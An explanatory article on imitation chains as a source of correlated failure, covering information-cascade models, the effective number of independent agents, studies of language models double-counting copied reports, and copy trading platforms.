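# Imitation chains among automated agents as a source of correlated failure

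## What imitation chains are and how agents come to fail together

An imitation chain is a sequence of agents in which each agent's action depends on those of earlier agents. The agents can be people, but many are now programs, such as trading accounts that mirror another account, algorithms that sell when prices fall, and language models that read one another's answers before giving their own. Imitation chains are one source of correlated failure, in which many agents fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

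An error can spread through a chain of only three agents. Suppose A, B and C must each judge whether a company will default on its debt. Default and survival start out equally likely, and an agent that does its own research gets evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. The company is sound, but A's research turns up misleading evidence, and A reports a coming default. B skips the research and repeats A's verdict. C does its own research and finds, correctly, that the company will survive. This finding is C's private signal, meaning evidence that the other agents cannot see directly. But C also sees the two reports of default. If C treats them as independent findings, they outweigh its own, and it estimates a 70 percent chance of default. If C knew that B had only copied A, A's report and C's own finding would cancel out, leaving the estimate at 50 percent. Because C doesn't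 know this, it also reports default, and a fourth agent would see three reports of default.

C cannot solve this problem by reading the reports more carefully. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) compares two cases in which an agent holds two matching reports, each 70 percent reliable. The right degree of belief is 0.70 if one report is a copy of the other and about 0.845 if they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the reports can give the right answer in both.

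Language models make C's mistake, some more than others. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, so the models had little to go on except the reports in the prompt. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three identical reprints from different outlets. Phi4, a larger model from Microsoft, accepted 21 and 90 percent respectively. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story did not significantly change how often either model accepted the claims. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the note.

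A newer model can be less sensitive than its predecessor to whether reports share a source. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) varied whether reports rested on separate original records or on a shared one. This shifted the choices of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 70 percentage points but those of its successor, GPT-6 Sol, by less than one, although GPT-6 Sol reversed every choice when the sources swapped track records.

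### Four causes of joint failure

Many agents can make the same mistake because they copy one another, but three other causes can look the same from outside and need different remedies.

In direct copying, a follower repeats a leader's action, as B repeated A's. Copy trading accounts do this automatically with a leader's trades.

Agents can also react to the traces that others' actions leave behind, such as prices, without repeating the actions themselves. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) describes how a biologist found two booksellers' programs doing this on Amazon. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, an ordinary way to undercut a competitor. The rival then set its own price at 1.270589 times the new one, so each round raised both prices by about 27 percent. Used copies of the book started at $35.54, while the more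 expensive of the two new copies peaked at over $23 million before somebody noticed and the price fell to about $100.

Common inputs can lead agents to the same action or error without any contact between them. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, give the example of a sudden rise in interest rates, which makes stocks less attractive, so many investors each decide to cut their holdings at the same time. In Bara's example, three analysts write different, detailed arguments that all derive from one credit-rating report. A hard question is also a common input. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested groups of three language-model observers that had to read a teammate in the card game Hanabi. A statistical model that accounted only for how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate the observers were predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the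 rate expected if errors were independent.

The remaining cause is common design, or monoculture, in which many agents rely on the same model or on models that err alike. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes monoculture, which is present in the specification before agents interact, from conformity, which arises during their interaction. Monoculture can also extend across companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

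Waymo's driverless taxis gave a physical example in December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But because every car followed the same rules, the requests came in a concentrated spike that created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for a response. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride across the city.

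Even this case involved more than one mechanism. The blackout was a common input, and the cars responded to it alike because they shared a design. Some cars also reacted to traces left by others, since a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. In these accounts, no car copied another.

### Telling copying from the rest

Bikhchandani and Sharma say that an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing what others had decided, but does not invest once she finds that they have stayed out (or the other way round). This definition also provides a test for copying among agents. If the agents still agree when they can't see each other's actions but their other inputs stay the same, their agreement did not come from copying.

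Prices need separate treatment because they indirectly reflect other agents' actions. To rule out reaction to traces of those actions, an experimenter also has to replace the live price with one that the agents' trades cannot move. Any remaining agreement comes from common inputs or common design, and changing the inputs or the models one at a time should show which.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared how language-model agents chose with and without seeing other agents' choices. The 168,480 agents came in 13 populations, each built on a single model, and recommended songs from a list of 48 that they could not have encountered before. For each model, agents in one "world" could not see any other agent's recommendations, while agents in 16 more worlds saw how many recommendations each song had already received.

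The agents in every world shared a design and inputs, and those that worked alone agreed in the aggregate, with two random halves of their world producing nearly the same ranking of songs. When agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from that baseline in all 13 populations. Worlds with the same model and songs also diverged from one another, so the visible choices must have caused the differences between them.

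The test works on a pair of agents too. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven models classify texts alone, then again after seeing the answer and explanation of a model that disagreed. Most pairs scored above 0.5 on a scale of influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift). But in 7 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the task, the model moved further from its peer's answer.

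Markets rarely allow such experiments, which has blurred the meaning of "herding". Strictly, herding is convergence on one action because agents follow the choices of others. In its extreme form, the information cascade, agents take the same action whatever their private signals, so their actions reveal nothing new. Much of the literature uses "herding" for any similar behaviour. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the New York Federal Reserve, criticised empirical studies for looking for clusters of trades and calling whatever they found herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma call agreement that comes from shared circumstances "spurious" herding. They doubt that trading records alone can always distinguish it from true herding, since the data do not show the motive behind a trade.

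The looser usage has carried over to AI. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define herding narrowly as investors disregarding their private information to follow the market. They contrast this with a broader worry, which they find in a 2024 Financial Stability Board report, that firms with similar AI tools will trade alike. That broader worry is about monoculture. They also exclude collusion, which is deliberate coordination. A warning that AI will make markets "herd" can therefore refer to either copying or similar software.

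### How many independent agents are there?

Whatever the cause, the damage to a group's collective judgment has a simple measure. Take N agents whose errors each have variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error adds up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divides by N²:

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

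As more agents join, (1 − ρ)/N shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays. The average of n independent agents would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent agents, the number whose average would vary as much as that of the actual, correlated group:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
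|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If 1,000 agents are uncorrelated, their average has a thousandth of one agent's variance. With a correlation of 0.05, which would be easy to overlook, they are equivalent to only about 20 independent agents. At 0.3 they are equivalent to about 3.3, and the last 900 add almost nothing. These figures come from an old formula in survey sampling. The loss can be even larger with language models. In a simulated prediction market in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

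Bara's model explains why there is a ceiling on how much additional agents can help when they share a source. Each report contains the source's own error plus the reader's error in extracting the information. Adding readers averages out the reading errors, but the source's error is the same in every report. Bara tested this with a small language model that estimated a fictional company's revenue from a memo, with no agent copying another, and then pooled the estimates as if they were independent. The pooled 95 percent interval contained the truth 94 percent of the time with one report, but only 26 percent of the time with 32 reports from the same memo. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, coverage was 93 percent. The reading errors were also strongly correlated (about 0.72), so using the same model for every report lowered the ceiling further.

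Counting every source exactly once would be an overcorrection. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated that three agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and 1 if the reports are perfect copies. They then told models to count each source once. When the errors were independent, this instruction made the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse, because both had been weighing the reports almost exactly right without it.

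The formula has limits, since it gives 1.9 for the same case rather than their 1.7. It is exact for the variance of an average when all correlations are equal, and only a guide in other cases. The chance of a joint failure must be calculated separately. Two agents that each err 10 percent of the time will both be wrong 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and 3.7 percent of the time if they have a correlation of 0.3. The effective number also does not identify a cause, since copying and monoculture can produce the same ρ.

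### Why agents copy, and what automation changes

Copying is often a sensible choice for the agent that does it. In the opening example, B's verdict was 70 percent likely to be right, the same as if B had done its own research, and B did no research to get it. Combining its own research with A's report would not have made B more accurate either, because B would have had to guess whenever the two equally good findings disagreed. When the agent being copied is better informed, copying makes the follower more likely to be right. But C was worse off in the example, because it received one piece of evidence when it could have had two.

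Bikhchandani and Sharma add that fund managers' pay and terms of employment can reward imitation, and that some people prefer to conform. Imitation can also benefit the group. Hansen and Lee give the example of a run on a bank that really is insolvent, where depositors are right to copy the others' withdrawals.

People have always done this too, but programs differ partly in their speed. A human adviser might review each client's portfolio once a quarter, with different clients' reviews on different days, which spreads out the reactions. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that ran a risk check for every client every day, and compared them with automated advisers that reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The extreme market-wide falls caused by the advisers' own trading were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large with daily checks. Both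 kinds of adviser held identical market views, so the difference in the simulation came only from how they acted on those views.

Scale matters because adding a software agent costs almost nothing, whereas adding an analyst means paying a salary. These agents also run on only a few models. Kohli cites figures for September 2026 in which one provider had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use. At this concentration, Kohli calculates, the market views of AI-advised clients are about as diverse as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are.

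Automated agents can also copy more exactly than people do. A person who copies a trade usually does so late, in a different size and perhaps after second thoughts, and these differences keep the correlation below 1. A program can repeat an action to the last digit, and a model can repeat itself nearly as well. In experiments by Laustsen and colleagues, Google's Gemma 27B classified each text ten times and gave the same label every time for at least 97 percent of the texts in each task. Ten such answers are close to one opinion repeated, though they can look like agreement among ten judges.

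## How a few early choices can override everyone's private evidence

Knowing who had copied whom would have saved C in the opening example, but it does not protect a longer chain. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently showed that agents who reason perfectly and understand exactly how their predecessors reasoned can still all settle on the wrong action, even when their combined evidence is more than enough to find the right one.

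Banerjee's example is a choice between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. One hundred people arrive one at a time. They all start out believing that A has a 51 percent chance of being better, and each also has a private tip, all equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and chooses A. The second person can infer the first person's tip. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the shared belief and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. The same is true of everyone after, and all 100 end up at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known of two tips for B and one for A, and everyone from then on would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's choice does to the people behind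 her a "herd externality".

### Why the third agent copies

In the simplest version of the model, agents act in a fixed order, and each chooses to adopt or reject something. At the start, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each agent has a private signal that is right with probability q = 0.7, independently of the others, and sees the earlier actions but not the signals behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own signal, and no agent is rewarded for conforming.

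Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply here using odds. A signal in favour of adopting is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely if adopting is right as if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds that adopting is right by 7/3. A signal against adopting multiplies those odds by 3/7.

The first agent follows its signal. If the second agent's signal disagrees with the first agent's action, the odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, a tie, and it follows its own signal too. The first two actions therefore reveal two signals. Now suppose both agents adopted and the third agent's signal says to reject. Its odds in favour of adopting are

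(7/3) × (7/3) × (3/7) = 7/3,

or a probability of 70 percent, so it adopts. With a favourable signal it would have been 93 percent sure and would also have adopted. Its action no longer depends on its signal, and an information cascade has begun. The fourth agent understands this and ignores the third one's action. That leaves it with the same two early signals plus its own, and the same calculation tells it to adopt. So does every agent after it.

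If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel and the third agent is in the same position as the first. Copying starts as soon as one action is ahead by two. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that agents don't need to see the whole history for a cascade to start, since the difference between the number of adoptions and rejections contains all the information they need.

### How often the group is wrong

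To find the chance of a wrong cascade, take the agents in pairs. Both signals in a pair are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)². Otherwise they split and the process starts again. The split pairs only cause delay, so the chance that the group settles on the wrong action is

P(wrong) = (1 − q)² / [q² + (1 − q)²]

If each agent's private signal is right with probability q = 0.7, the chance that a cascade settles on the wrong choice is 0.09/0.58, or about 15.5 percent. Each successive pair of agents has a 58 percent chance of starting a cascade, so one starts after an average of 1/0.58 = 1.72 pairs, or about 3.4 choices. The chance that ten agents choose without starting a cascade is 1.3 percent.

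If 101 agents instead each followed their own signal and decided by majority vote, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 cases at q = 0.7.

| Accuracy of each signal | Chain settles on wrong action | Mean choices before copying starts | Majority of 101 independent agents is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40.1% | 4.0 | 15.6% |
| 0.6 | 30.8% | 3.8 | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 0.0013% |
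| 0.8 | 5.9% | 2.9 | less than one in a billion |

A vote among 101 agents whose signals are barely better than a coin toss is about as reliable as a chain of agents whose signals are right 70 percent of the time. Making the chain longer doesn't help, because the additional agents only copy.

Still, each copier does better than it would alone, with an 84.5 percent chance of being right instead of 70 percent. Eyster and Rabin (2010) note in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* that rational herding never makes anyone worse off on average than if they had observed nobody. The group does worse than it could because it doesn't use all the evidence its members have.

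The error rate is sensitive to how agents break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that an undecided agent tosses a coin, and in their version the chance of a wrong cascade at q = 0.7 is 24.7 percent. The second agent's adoption may then be only the result of a coin toss, so it is weaker evidence, but the third agent copies it anyway. In the restaurant example, with tips that are right 70 percent of the time, a 51 to 49 lean towards A in general opinion raises the chance of ending up at the worse restaurant from 15.5 to about 24 percent, because one tip for A is then enough to start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved more generally that weak public information, released before anyone has chosen, can leave some people worse off.

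Wrong herds don't depend on there being only two options. In Banerjee's full model there is a continuous range of options, of which one is right. A person has a tip with probability α, and a tip is right with probability β. People without a tip copy somebody, and once two people have chosen the same option, others abandon their own tips to join them, unless their tip matches an option that somebody has already picked. The chance that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population, is

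(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)]

If people choose in turn after seeing earlier choices, half of them have tips, and half the tips are right, the chance that nobody chooses correctly is one third. If the same people chose without watching each other, a large enough population would almost certainly include many who chose correctly.

### What breaks a cascade

A cascade is fragile because it may rest on only two private signals, even after a million agents have joined it. Suppose agents are wrongly adopting, and a public report as reliable as one private signal provides evidence against adopting. For the next agent whose own signal favors rejecting, the odds that adopting is right are now 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, so it follows its signal and its action is informative again. If agents toss coins to break ties, a public report that is right only 57 percent of the time is enough.

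Even occasional public reports make a large difference in the long run. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the chance that the 1,000th agent is in a correct cascade when private signals are right 75 percent of the time. It was 81 percent with no reports, 86 percent with an average of one report per 1,000 agents, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

Their historical examples are less convincing than the arithmetic. In one New Mexico village, the share of maize growers using a high-yielding hybrid seed rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949. They offer this as a possible cascade that reversed, but the villagers had decided that the new maize tasted worse, which could explain the reversal without a cascade.

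A well-informed agent can also break a cascade if it comes late in the sequence, but it can do harm if it goes first. Suppose every agent's signal is right 70 percent of the time except the first agent's, which is right 71 percent of the time. The second agent copies the first even when their signals conflict, and so does everyone after it, so the whole group is right 71 percent of the time. If the first agent's signal is right only 69 percent of the time, the second agent uses its own signal, and the chain ends up right about 80 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be best for the least informed to decide first, though they don't see how that order would arise by itself. Banerjee suggests preventing the first few agents from seeing one another's choices.

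So far no agent has had a signal strong enough to overrule the crowd. In a cascade based on two signals of 70 percent, an agent would need a contrary signal more than 84.5 percent reliable to break away. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) studies signals that vary in strength. If their strength has no upper limit, some agent eventually gets a signal that outweighs the crowd and breaks away, and its successors infer that its signal must have been very strong. A long period in which nobody breaks away is also evidence that the crowd is right, because strong contrary signals would probably have turned up if it were wrong. Lasting error is therefore possible only if the strength of private signals is limited. The paper also distinguishes herds from cascades, showing that agents can all end up acting alike even though each would still have acted differently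 on a strong enough signal.

By Eyster and Rabin's formula, the chance of a wrong herd is at most about 5 percent if the strongest possible signal makes an agent 95 percent sure. If agents choose among four graded actions instead of two, the maximum falls to about 1 percent. But strong signals may be rare. If one agent in 10,000 gets a signal that can overturn a wrong herd, thousands of agents will probably make the wrong choice before that happens.

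Smith and Sørensen found that learning can fail in another way when agents have different preferences. An observer may be unable to tell whether a predecessor's choice reflected its evidence or its preferences. Beliefs can settle at a point where nobody learns anything decisive from past choices, and agents with the same preferences remain split between two actions indefinitely.

Cascades need actions that are too coarse to convey what an agent knows, such as a choice between yes and no. A wider range of actions can prevent them. Banerjee considers agents that estimate an unknown quantity and can each announce any number. Each announcement then reveals the evidence behind it, and the estimates converge on the truth.

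### Agents that count copies as evidence

All of this assumes that agents discount copies correctly, which some of the language models in the previous section failed to do. Eyster and Rabin worked out what happens when every agent in a chain makes this mistake. Their naive agents assume that each predecessor acted only on its own private signal, even though predecessors were also watching others.

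They put these agents in a setting where rational agents would always learn the truth. Each agent reports exactly how likely it thinks a claim is, and signals can be of any strength. Write λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the logarithms of the odds that each signal implies, so that independent evidence can simply be added. The first agent reports λ₁ and the second λ₁ + λ₂. A rational third agent sees that the second report already includes the first, and arrives at λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃. A naive one adds both reports to its own signal:

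λ₁ + (λ₁ + λ₂) + λ₃ = 2λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃

The fourth agent counts the first signal four times, and the count doubles with each further agent. The tenth agent gives the first signal a weight of 256, the second a weight of 128, and its own a weight of one. The first signal always has half the total weight, so later agents can do little to correct an early mistake.

Eyster and Rabin simulated chains of naive and rational agents whose private signals pointed the right way three times out of four and ranged from worthless to almost conclusive. The tenth agent was at least 95 percent sure of the wrong answer in 11 percent of naive chains and 0.2 percent of rational ones. In the naive chains that went wrong, later agents stayed wrong and became fully confident, even though new and accurate signals kept arriving.

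Rational agents are rarely both very confident and wrong. If two answers start out equally likely, an agent following Bayes' rule will be 99 percent sure of the wrong one in at most about 1 percent of cases, whatever evidence it sees. Rational cascades can therefore be wrong often, but only if the agents in them remain fairly unsure. Rational copying can't explain why many agents would often be certain of something false, though double counting might.

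The difference also matters for yes-or-no choices. When private signals are 70 percent accurate, naive and rational agents start copying at the same point, so both kinds of chain go wrong 15.5 percent of the time. But after ten adoptions in a row, a rational observer is still only 84.5 percent sure that adopting is right, while a naive one is 99.98 percent sure. If a public report that is 99 percent reliable then favors rejecting, rational agents reverse immediately. A naive agent keeps adopting even if its own signal also favors rejecting, because it is still about 95 percent sure that the others were right. Naive cascades therefore become harder to reverse as they grow, and a public correction that would have ended one early on no longer works.

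Naive agents can do worse than if they had ignored everyone. Eyster and Rabin give a case in which the penalty for a wrong estimate rises with the fourth power of the error. An agent that always answers "50 percent" then incurs an average penalty of 1/16, whereas naive agents late in the chain incur about 1/9. Three naive agents that take turns indefinitely may also converge on the wrong answer, even though each receives new evidence every turn and could learn the truth by ignoring the other two.

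Eyster and Rabin describe their model as an extreme case and don't expect it to fit experimental data closely. People in experiments also make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to what others do. In their view, how agents weigh early signals against late ones matters more for long-run accuracy, and double counting distorts that weighting.

### Why prices change the argument

In the models so far, the price of adopting stays the same as more agents adopt. In a market, buying raises the price, and Avery and Zemsky (1998) showed in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* that this can remove the reason to herd.

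Hansen and Lee, who later ran a version of this market with language models as traders, set out the equations. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders arrive one at a time, each with a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, sets the price at the asset's expected value given the trades so far. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and to 84.5 after two. In the earlier model, a third trader with a bad signal would have copied the first two. Here it values the asset at 70, as calculated earlier, so it sells at 84.5. A third trader with a good signal would value the asset at about 93 and buy. The price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so a trader's only advantage is its own signal. Every trade therefore remains informative, and no cascade can start.

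The objection applies only where the price responds to what agents do. If the market maker keeps the price fixed, herding returns once purchases outnumber sales by two. Most choices outside markets resemble the fixed-price case, since no price rises as more agents repeat the same answer to a question.

Herding can also return in a market with flexible prices if the market maker is unsure whether an event has changed the asset's value. In Hansen and Lee's version, an event has a 15 percent chance of occurring and moves the value from 50 to either 0 or 100. If it occurs, 95 percent of traders receive a signal about it and the rest trade at random. If it does not occur, all trades are random. A trader with a signal knows that the event has occurred, but the market maker can only infer this from the trades.

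After two purchases, the market maker still thinks they were probably random, and Hansen and Lee's formula puts the price at only about 58. (It would be about 60 if the market maker also took the purchases as a sign that an event had occurred.) A third trader with a bad signal knows that both purchases almost certainly came from informed traders. Combining the purchases with its own signal, it values the asset at 68.6, well above the price, so it buys despite the bad signal.

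This herding need not last. The third trader would have bought either way, so its purchase is no evidence of whether the news is good or bad, but it does make it more likely that an event has occurred. If the market maker accounts for this, the price rises to about 68.9, just above what a trader with a bad signal thinks the asset is worth, so the fourth trader follows its own signal again. Avery and Zemsky conclude that such herding need not distort prices, because market participants know how little the trades reveal.

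In the model, large mispricing occurs only when the market is also uncertain about how well informed the traders are. A run of purchases may then come from many well-informed traders or from a few poorly informed ones and their followers. If the market mistakes followers for informed traders, the price rises as though each purchase were new evidence and can temporarily move far from the asset's value.

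## Copy trading: one account's losses repeated in many

A copy trading account repeats another account's trades automatically, whereas a trader in the previous section's market models could look at the price and decide it was too late to join others in buying. The account's owner, the follower, chooses another account as leader and sets aside some money, which a platform such as eToro or ZuluTrade uses to copy the leader's trades until the follower disconnects. The leader can be a person or a program. *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), a report by IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, notes that some brokers offer algorithms as leaders.

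### From choosing a leader to disconnecting

Followers usually find a leader through a ranking. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) describes platforms that rank traders by recent return or by the percentage of their trades that made money, sometimes with a risk score. Most platforms reward leaders for attracting followers. At the time, eToro paid some leaders up to 2 percent a year of the money under their management. ZuluTrade paid leaders a commission on their followers' trading volume, which gave leaders a reason to trade more often.

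Most followers copy the same few leaders. In May 2018, eToro ranked 193,701 users, but only 2,417 had any followers. The most popular 5 percent of those leaders, about 120 accounts, accounted for 92.8 percent of the copying relationships. Even on ZuluTrade, the least concentrated of the four platforms that Apesteguia and colleagues compared, the top 5 percent of leaders accounted for 61.1 percent of these relationships.

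Once a follower has allocated money, the platform copies the leader's trades in proportion. If the leader invests 1 percent of its portfolio in a currency, the platform invests 1 percent of the follower's allocation in it too. The two therefore gain and lose the same percentages, apart from fees and differences in price, even if one has $500 and the other $500,000. Proportional copying also reproduces the leader's leverage, meaning its use of borrowed money to hold larger positions.

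The platform copies the leader's orders in real time, but the followers' orders still come after the leader's. IOSCO warns that when a leader has many followers, the followers' orders can move the price, so some of them pay more than the leader when buying and get less when selling.

Some platforms let followers set a stop rule tied to the leader's performance, and a follower can disconnect by hand at any time. Disconnecting closes every copied position at the current market price, so if many followers disconnect at once, their sales also happen at once.

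### When the leader loses everything

Suppose a leader with $10,000 borrows enough to buy $100,000 of an asset priced at 100, which is tenfold leverage. Five hundred followers have each allocated $2,000, so the platform buys $20,000 of the asset for each of them, or $10 million in total. This example ignores fees and assumes that brokers let positions run until the money is gone. Every 1 percent fall in the price costs each account 10 percent of its money. If the price falls by 10 percent, the leader and all the followers have nothing left, and the followers have lost $1 million between them. All 501 accounts fail because of one decision, so their effective number of independent agents is one.

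Suppose each follower has a stop rule that sells everything after a 40 percent loss, which happens when the price reaches 96. If the followers can sell at 96, each loses $800 and keeps $1,200, whatever happens to the leader afterwards. But if the price dips to 95 and then climbs to 105, the leader ends with a 50 percent gain, while the followers have already sold at a loss. The rule also can't guarantee the sale price. If bad news takes the price straight from 97 to 91, the followers sell at 91 and lose 90 percent.

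The followers' own selling can do similar damage. They hold the same position with the same stop, so they all try to sell at once. Suppose this pushes the price steadily down from 96 to 93. They sell at 94.5 on average and lose 55 percent, and the last to sell lose 70 percent.

| What happens | Average selling price | Loss per follower | Loss for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stops, price falls to 90 | 90 | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
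| Stops at 96, no price impact | 96 | $800 | $400,000 |
| Stops at 96, but price jumps from 97 to 91 | 91 | $1,800 | $900,000 |
| Stops at 96, joint exit pushes price to 93 | 94.5 | $1,100 | $550,000 |

The joint exit also hurts the leader. If the bad news alone would have taken the price no lower than 96, the leader would have lost 40 percent and could have carried on. After its followers sell, it is down 70 percent. With twice the price impact, their selling would have pushed the price to 90 and ruined the leader.

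Followers can make a leader's results look better by buying the same asset after it and raising the price. If their purchases raise the price by 3 percent, a leader with tenfold leverage shows a 30 percent gain on paper, though nothing else about the asset has changed. That gain could improve the leader's ranking and attract more followers.

Splitting money among several leaders helps each follower more than it helps the group. Suppose every follower divides its money equally among k leaders whose returns are independent and equally variable. The returns of two followers who share m leaders then have a correlation of m/k. If everyone picks the same two popular leaders, each follower's variance is half what it would be with one leader, but the correlation is still 1, so they all do badly on the same days.

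Followers' losses depend as much on what they copy as on whom they copy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, lost 67 percent in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up*). Lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell most of its public holdings to Citadel at a 10 percent discount. More than 5,000 people were copying the fund through an app called Autopilot, and their copied portfolios lost about 30 percent that month.

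Autopilot buys the shares that well-known investors disclose in quarterly filings, and it doesn't borrow, bet against stocks or trade derivatives. Its users copied the fund's stock picks without its leverage. They also avoided its forced sale, because no lender could demand collateral from them and the app updates only when a new filing appears. When the shares recovered, the copied portfolio rose 35 percent from its low. Stanciuc attributes the gap in losses to leverage, though the discounted sale must have widened it. Without leverage, the followers lost less, but they all held the same 14 stocks and so lost money at the same time.

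### Which leaders people follow

The largest body of data comes from eToro. *When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) analysed 164,634 traders, mostly in currencies, from April to October 2013. About 73 percent of them mirrored another trader at least once. These traders lost an average of 0.11 percent per trade, while those who never mirrored gained about 0.01 percent. The mirroring traders lost an average of 0.61 percent on mirrored trades and 0.07 percent on trades they chose themselves.

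These figures are fractions of the full value of a position, not of the money the trader put up. With tenfold leverage, a loss of 61 basis points (0.61 percent) on the position would have been 6.1 percent of the trader's own money. eToro did not cap leverage at the time.

The comparison doesn't prove that copying caused the losses. Comparing the same group's mirrored and independent trades addresses the objection that worse traders are more likely to copy, but the two kinds of trade may have differed in risk, timing or currency. Joseph and colleagues also counted a trade only when the trader closed it, so losing positions that were still open don't appear.

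How users chose leaders may be part of the explanation. eToro showed how many people were mirroring each trader and how that trader had performed over the past 30 days. For the average trader, the correlation between the two over time was only 0.11. Past performance also did not predict later performance.

Joseph and colleagues then estimated what made people start mirroring a trader. Their model gave popularity a coefficient of 15.68 and performance a coefficient of 0.34, which they take as evidence that popularity mattered far more. The 46-fold difference between the coefficients doesn't measure how much more it mattered, because the size of each depends on how they normalised the two measures before fitting the model, which they don't explain. If one unit is a standard deviation, one extra unit of popularity would multiply the odds of being chosen by more than six million, which is hard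 to believe. If one unit is the gap between the least and most popular trader, somebody with 1 percent of the top trader's following would have only about 17 percent better odds than somebody with no followers.

The comparison group is another problem. For each leader a person chose, the model included another trader whom that person was not mirroring. Most traders have few followers and seldom appear in rankings, so people may appear to prefer popular leaders partly because they never see many of the others. The data still support the weaker conclusion that people mostly chose leaders who were already popular.

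Followers therefore copied both their leaders' trades and other followers' choice of leader. This choice resembles the fixed-price case in the previous section, because following a popular leader costs no more than following an obscure one.

On eToro, the 30-day results of pairs of active traders had an average correlation of 0.07. By the formula in the first section, even an unlimited number of such traders would be equivalent to only about 14 independent ones. Some of that correlation must come from trading the same currencies on the same news, but copying alone can also produce correlation. In a simulation by Joseph and colleagues, each trader's own investments were independent, so only mirroring could link them, and the average correlation was still 0.04, equivalent to at most 25 independent traders. The simulated traders followed about ten leaders each, compared with 2.26 on eToro, so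 the simulation doesn't show how much copying contributed to the correlation on the real platform.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that platforms should encourage people to choose whom to copy by performance instead. This raised returns in their simulation, but the simulated traders had good and bad spells that lasted long enough for followers to exploit. Performance on eToro did not persist in this way. A performance ranking can also lead everybody to copy the same trader.

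In a laboratory experiment, Apesteguia and colleagues had 176 students in Heidelberg choose among four assets, one of them safe. The riskiest usually rose quickly but had a 4 percent chance of crashing in each of up to 40 periods, so anyone who held it for all 40 had about an 80 percent chance of a crash. Based on an earlier test of the students' attitudes to risk, only three of them should have wanted it.

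The students chose an asset twice. Before the second choice, one group received no information about others, and 32.5 percent of them picked the riskiest asset. Another group saw a list of 80 earlier participants, ranked by profit, with the asset each had chosen, and 48 percent picked the riskiest one. A third group saw the same list and could also press a button to copy someone on it. In that group, 65 percent either picked the riskiest asset or copied someone who had previously held it.

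Of the 48 students who could copy, 17 did, and 12 of those copied the person at the top of the list. A list ranked by profit favours people who took large risks and were lucky, and a reader can't tell their luck from skill. The students who copied tended to be more cautious, though this result weakened when the analysis included other characteristics.

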